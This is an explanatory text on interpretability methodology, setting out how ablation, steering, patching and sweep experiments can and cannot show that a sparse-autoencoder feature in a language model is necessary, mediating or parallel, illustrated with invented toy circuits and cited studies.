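*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Testing necessity therefore requires removing the feature, by setting it to zero, to its mean over ordinary text, or to its value from a matched prompt on which it is off. A negative multiple puts something else in the feature's place, so a changed answer at −1 doesn't show that the feature was necessary. Support-preserving resampling can't show necessity either, because the feature stays on.

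Researchers disagree about using zero as the ablation value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* makes an exception for sparse autoencoders, whose features are zero by default.

The two views are compatible because the advice about mean ablation concerns components such as attention heads, whose outputs are rarely zero. If zero ablation changes the answer but replacing the activation with its mean over a narrow task doesn't, zero ablation is the better test of necessity.

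Even when setting a feature to zero changes the model's answer, the result can still mislead. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, removing a single feature can raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%, but the features with the largest effects are mostly the cancelling ones described earlier. Setting more features to zero helps to identify them, because the damage shrinks once a cancelling feature's partners are also removed, whereas it grows as more twin causes are removed.

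An unchanged answer at zero is also weak evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey of 138 studies, points out that it may reflect redundant computation rather than irrelevance. Ameisen and colleagues call necessity a restrictive standard, because several mechanisms often contribute to one output in parallel. S₁ in circuit B isn't necessary, although any good explanation of the circuit would include it.

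### Whether a group is necessary

The main test for a group of features is to set them all to zero together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) is a good example. The researchers selected features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt, set them to zero at the last token and kept the error term. They compared each set with other sets of the same size whose features were active about as often and as strongly. In all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than the comparison sets would predict. Without this comparison, a large group might seem important only because removing that many active features damages the model.

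The test can fail if the group is incomplete. If circuit B had a third feature with an activation of 4, setting only two of the three to zero would leave the margin at 0.5, so the model would still answer X. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), researchers often assume without saying so that the components they edit cover all the causal pathways and that the dictionary contains all the relevant features.

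Self-repair can also leave the group incomplete, because a backup feature may be off on the original run. The experimenter has to hold such backups at zero during the edited run as well.

Testing every combination of features is impractical because ten candidates form 1,023 possible groups, and each added feature roughly doubles that number. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, as a compromise. It also recommends the reverse experiment, activating a feature where it was off, which can reveal one twin cause without removing the other.

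### The direction of an effect

To say that a feature pushes the model towards X, an experimenter needs to know how the margin responds near the feature's natural value. Making small changes to the activation is the most direct test, and support-preserving resampling is also useful, although it doesn't test necessity. Raising the activation from 4 to 5 raises the margin by 1 in circuits A and B and leaves it unchanged in circuit C. Zero ablation agrees with this test in each circuit. Negative steering with M = −1 suggests that S supports X in circuit C too, which is false for every value S normally takes.

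A negative value can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose that S in circuit C also opposes X slightly, so that the margin is 2 − 0.25 × S − 3 × O. The margin is normally 1. Removing the feature raises it to 2, making X more likely, but reversing the feature at M = −1 lowers it to 0, making X less likely. The result at zero reflects the feature's normal influence, while the result at −1 comes mostly from O.

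*Many Are My Names* steers features in both directions and draws conclusions only from an effect's direction and consistency, not from how it varies with steering strength. The effect must appear both with and without random sampling of the output. This requirement guards against a lucky sample, but circuit C would meet it every time. The paper also reports narrative features that brought out the model's default assistant persona when steered negatively. These features may normally suppress the persona, or their opposite direction may just happen to activate it. Setting them to zero in a story would help to distinguish the two explanations.

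The choice of measure matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an edit that damages a model indiscriminately tends to even out its predictions. When the model favours the wrong answer, this damage looks like a push towards the right one. By the same reasoning, when the model strongly favours X, almost any destructive edit will seem to show that the feature supported X. Examining the logits separately and testing an equal edit in the positive direction helps to catch this mistake.

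Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these experiments. Guo and colleagues tried to predict the effect of zeroing a feature with a linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's activation. Among cases with a nonzero effect, the probe got the sign right in only 17–35%, while the gradient got it right in more than 90%.

### Whether one feature acts through another

Showing that S acts through T requires measuring whether setting S to zero changes both T and the output, and whether the output still changes when T is held at its original value. In circuit A, holding T at 4 while setting S to zero keeps the margin at 3.5, so the whole effect passes through T. If the margin fell anyway, S would also affect the output by another route.

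For this purpose, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which an edit reaches only one chosen later component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a structure where S affects the output only through T from one where S affects the output directly and T merely strengthens or weakens that signal.

A negative value can activate a connection that is normally inactive. At M = −1 in circuit C, S acts through O, and holding O at zero restores the margin to 2. But S acts through O only when edited, because O is off whenever S has a natural value.

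Confirming each link separately isn't enough either, because dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, it would help guarantee a complete chain if every path from the first cause to the outcome passed through the middle cause. Single features in a language model will rarely meet this condition.

The middle link is still worth studying. In Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing leading into it. When the paper measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, it found a chain of features, first for specific numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

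A patch that uses values from a real prompt can still change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use. The survey of sparse autoencoders gives an example with a three-number state, which is (2, 0, 1) on one prompt and (0, 0, 0) on another. The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so only the third produces the difference between the prompts. Copying the part of the state along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the first prompt into the second changes the state to (1, 1, 0) and the output to 1, as on the first prompt, although the third number hasn't changed. The edit took information from the first number, which the output ignores, and wrote it into the second, which is normally inactive. Patching the numbers separately exposes the problem, because neither of the first two changes the output alone.

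### Whether two paths are parallel

Two paths are parallel if each affects the output without going through the other. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features in turn. Each intervention had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group of features, as expected from the graph. If setting one path's features to zero leaves the other path intact, but setting them to a negative value weakens it, the cause may be normalisation or an interfering connection rather than a normal dependence.

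Parallel paths can combine in different ways. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three:

| Combination | Remove one path | Remove both | Restore one where both are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | effect lost | effect lost | no effect |
| OR (either enough) | little change | effect lost | effect restored |
| Adder (contributions add up) | effect reduced | effect lost | effect partly restored |

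They sorted the connections in GPT-2 small using removal and restoration experiments, on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Removing one connection of an OR gate then made little difference to the output, whereas removing one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. This is partly a consistency check, since similar interventions had defined the categories, but it suggests that twin causes occur in practice. In 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* had noted that nobody had yet shown fully simultaneous twins in a large language model, and predicted that most causes would have additive effects.

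Evidence about sparse features is harder to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model of gene activity in cells, ablating two features from the same biological pathway together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median redundancy ratio of 0.74 over 20 pairs. The paper treats this as redundancy. In a pure OR gate, however, the joint effect is larger than the sum, because neither ablation does anything alone. A smaller joint effect is consistent with features that act on the same targets, so that the first ablation leaves less for the second to remove. Circuit B's margin behaves this way. Ablating either feature alone lowers it by 4, and ablating both lowers it by only 5.

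Freezing attention patterns can also make two paths look separate, whatever the replacement value.

### The size of an effect

In circuit C, the effect of S on the margin is 0 under zero ablation, −3 at M = −1 and −51 at M = −5. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value, so a statement of size needs to include that value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit measures the effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, and doesn't establish that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises.

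Zero ablation is the natural reference for measuring how much the feature contributes on a prompt. If zero ablation and negative steering agreed after allowing for the size of the edit, that would support a proportional response, in which M = −1 has twice the effect of zero ablation. In circuit A, both edits have an effect of −4 because zero ablation already brings T to its floor. In circuit B, the effect grows only from −4 to −5.

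Self-repair can make even the effect at zero misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. The remaining 30% is the net effect of removing the component, but it understates what the component contributed before it was removed.

They prefer to measure the difference between two logits rather than a probability, because each component adds roughly linearly to the logit difference. Measures that count only right and wrong answers are cruder still, and can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold.

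### An order for the tests

A sweep is a good place to start, because it needs only one feature and one prompt. The experimenter lowers M from 1 through 0 to negative values in small steps and records the margin each time. The invented circuits give these curves:

| Circuit | Margin starts to fall at | Model stops answering X at | Margin levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M = 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
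| B | M = 1 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| B with T limited to 4 | M = 0 | −0.875 | −1 |
| C | M = −0.75 | −0.92 | never |

A fall in the margin between M = 1 and M = 0 shows that the feature contributes within its natural range, even if the answer changes only at a lower M. A curve that is flat down to 0 and bends below it could come from either twin causes or an artefact. The last two circuits lose X at almost the same point, so the answer alone wouldn't distinguish them. A margin that falls without limit suggests that the edit is adding something new, unless the margin has fallen at the same rate since M = 1, as it would if the feature were directly connected to the logit.

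Next, the experimenter chooses the group of similar features before measuring their effects, then sets the whole group to zero. If this changes the model's answer and zeroing comparable groups doesn't, the negative values in the sweep were probably offsetting the other similar features. If the answer doesn't change, an artefact becomes more likely, though the group may still be incomplete.

The third test uses a matched prompt, in both directions. The choice of prompt determines which property the test isolates. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence to find where it represents the language. The sufficiency test, which puts the feature's original value into the altered run, reveals twin causes. In circuit B, the margin is −0.5 with both features off, and restoring S₁ to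 4 raises it to 0.5, which brings back X. In circuit C, restoring S to 4 can't bring back X on any prompt. However, a feature that fails to restore the answer may still have a role, because a feature in an AND gate can't restore it alone.

The last step is to run controls, which matter most when a conclusion still depends on a negative value. The experimenter can steer with random vectors of equal length, hold newly active features at zero, and correct for overlap between a feature's direction and the direction being measured. *Many Are My Names* measured how far steering moved the model along an axis between the assistant and other personas. A feature can move the model's state along that axis just by pointing partly in the same direction, so the researchers steered 40 random features to estimate how much movement this overlap normally produces, and counted only the excess.

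The controls worth running depend on the claim. According to the survey, side effects on unrelated tasks weaken the claim that an intervention is specific, but they don't refute the claim that it changed the target behaviour.
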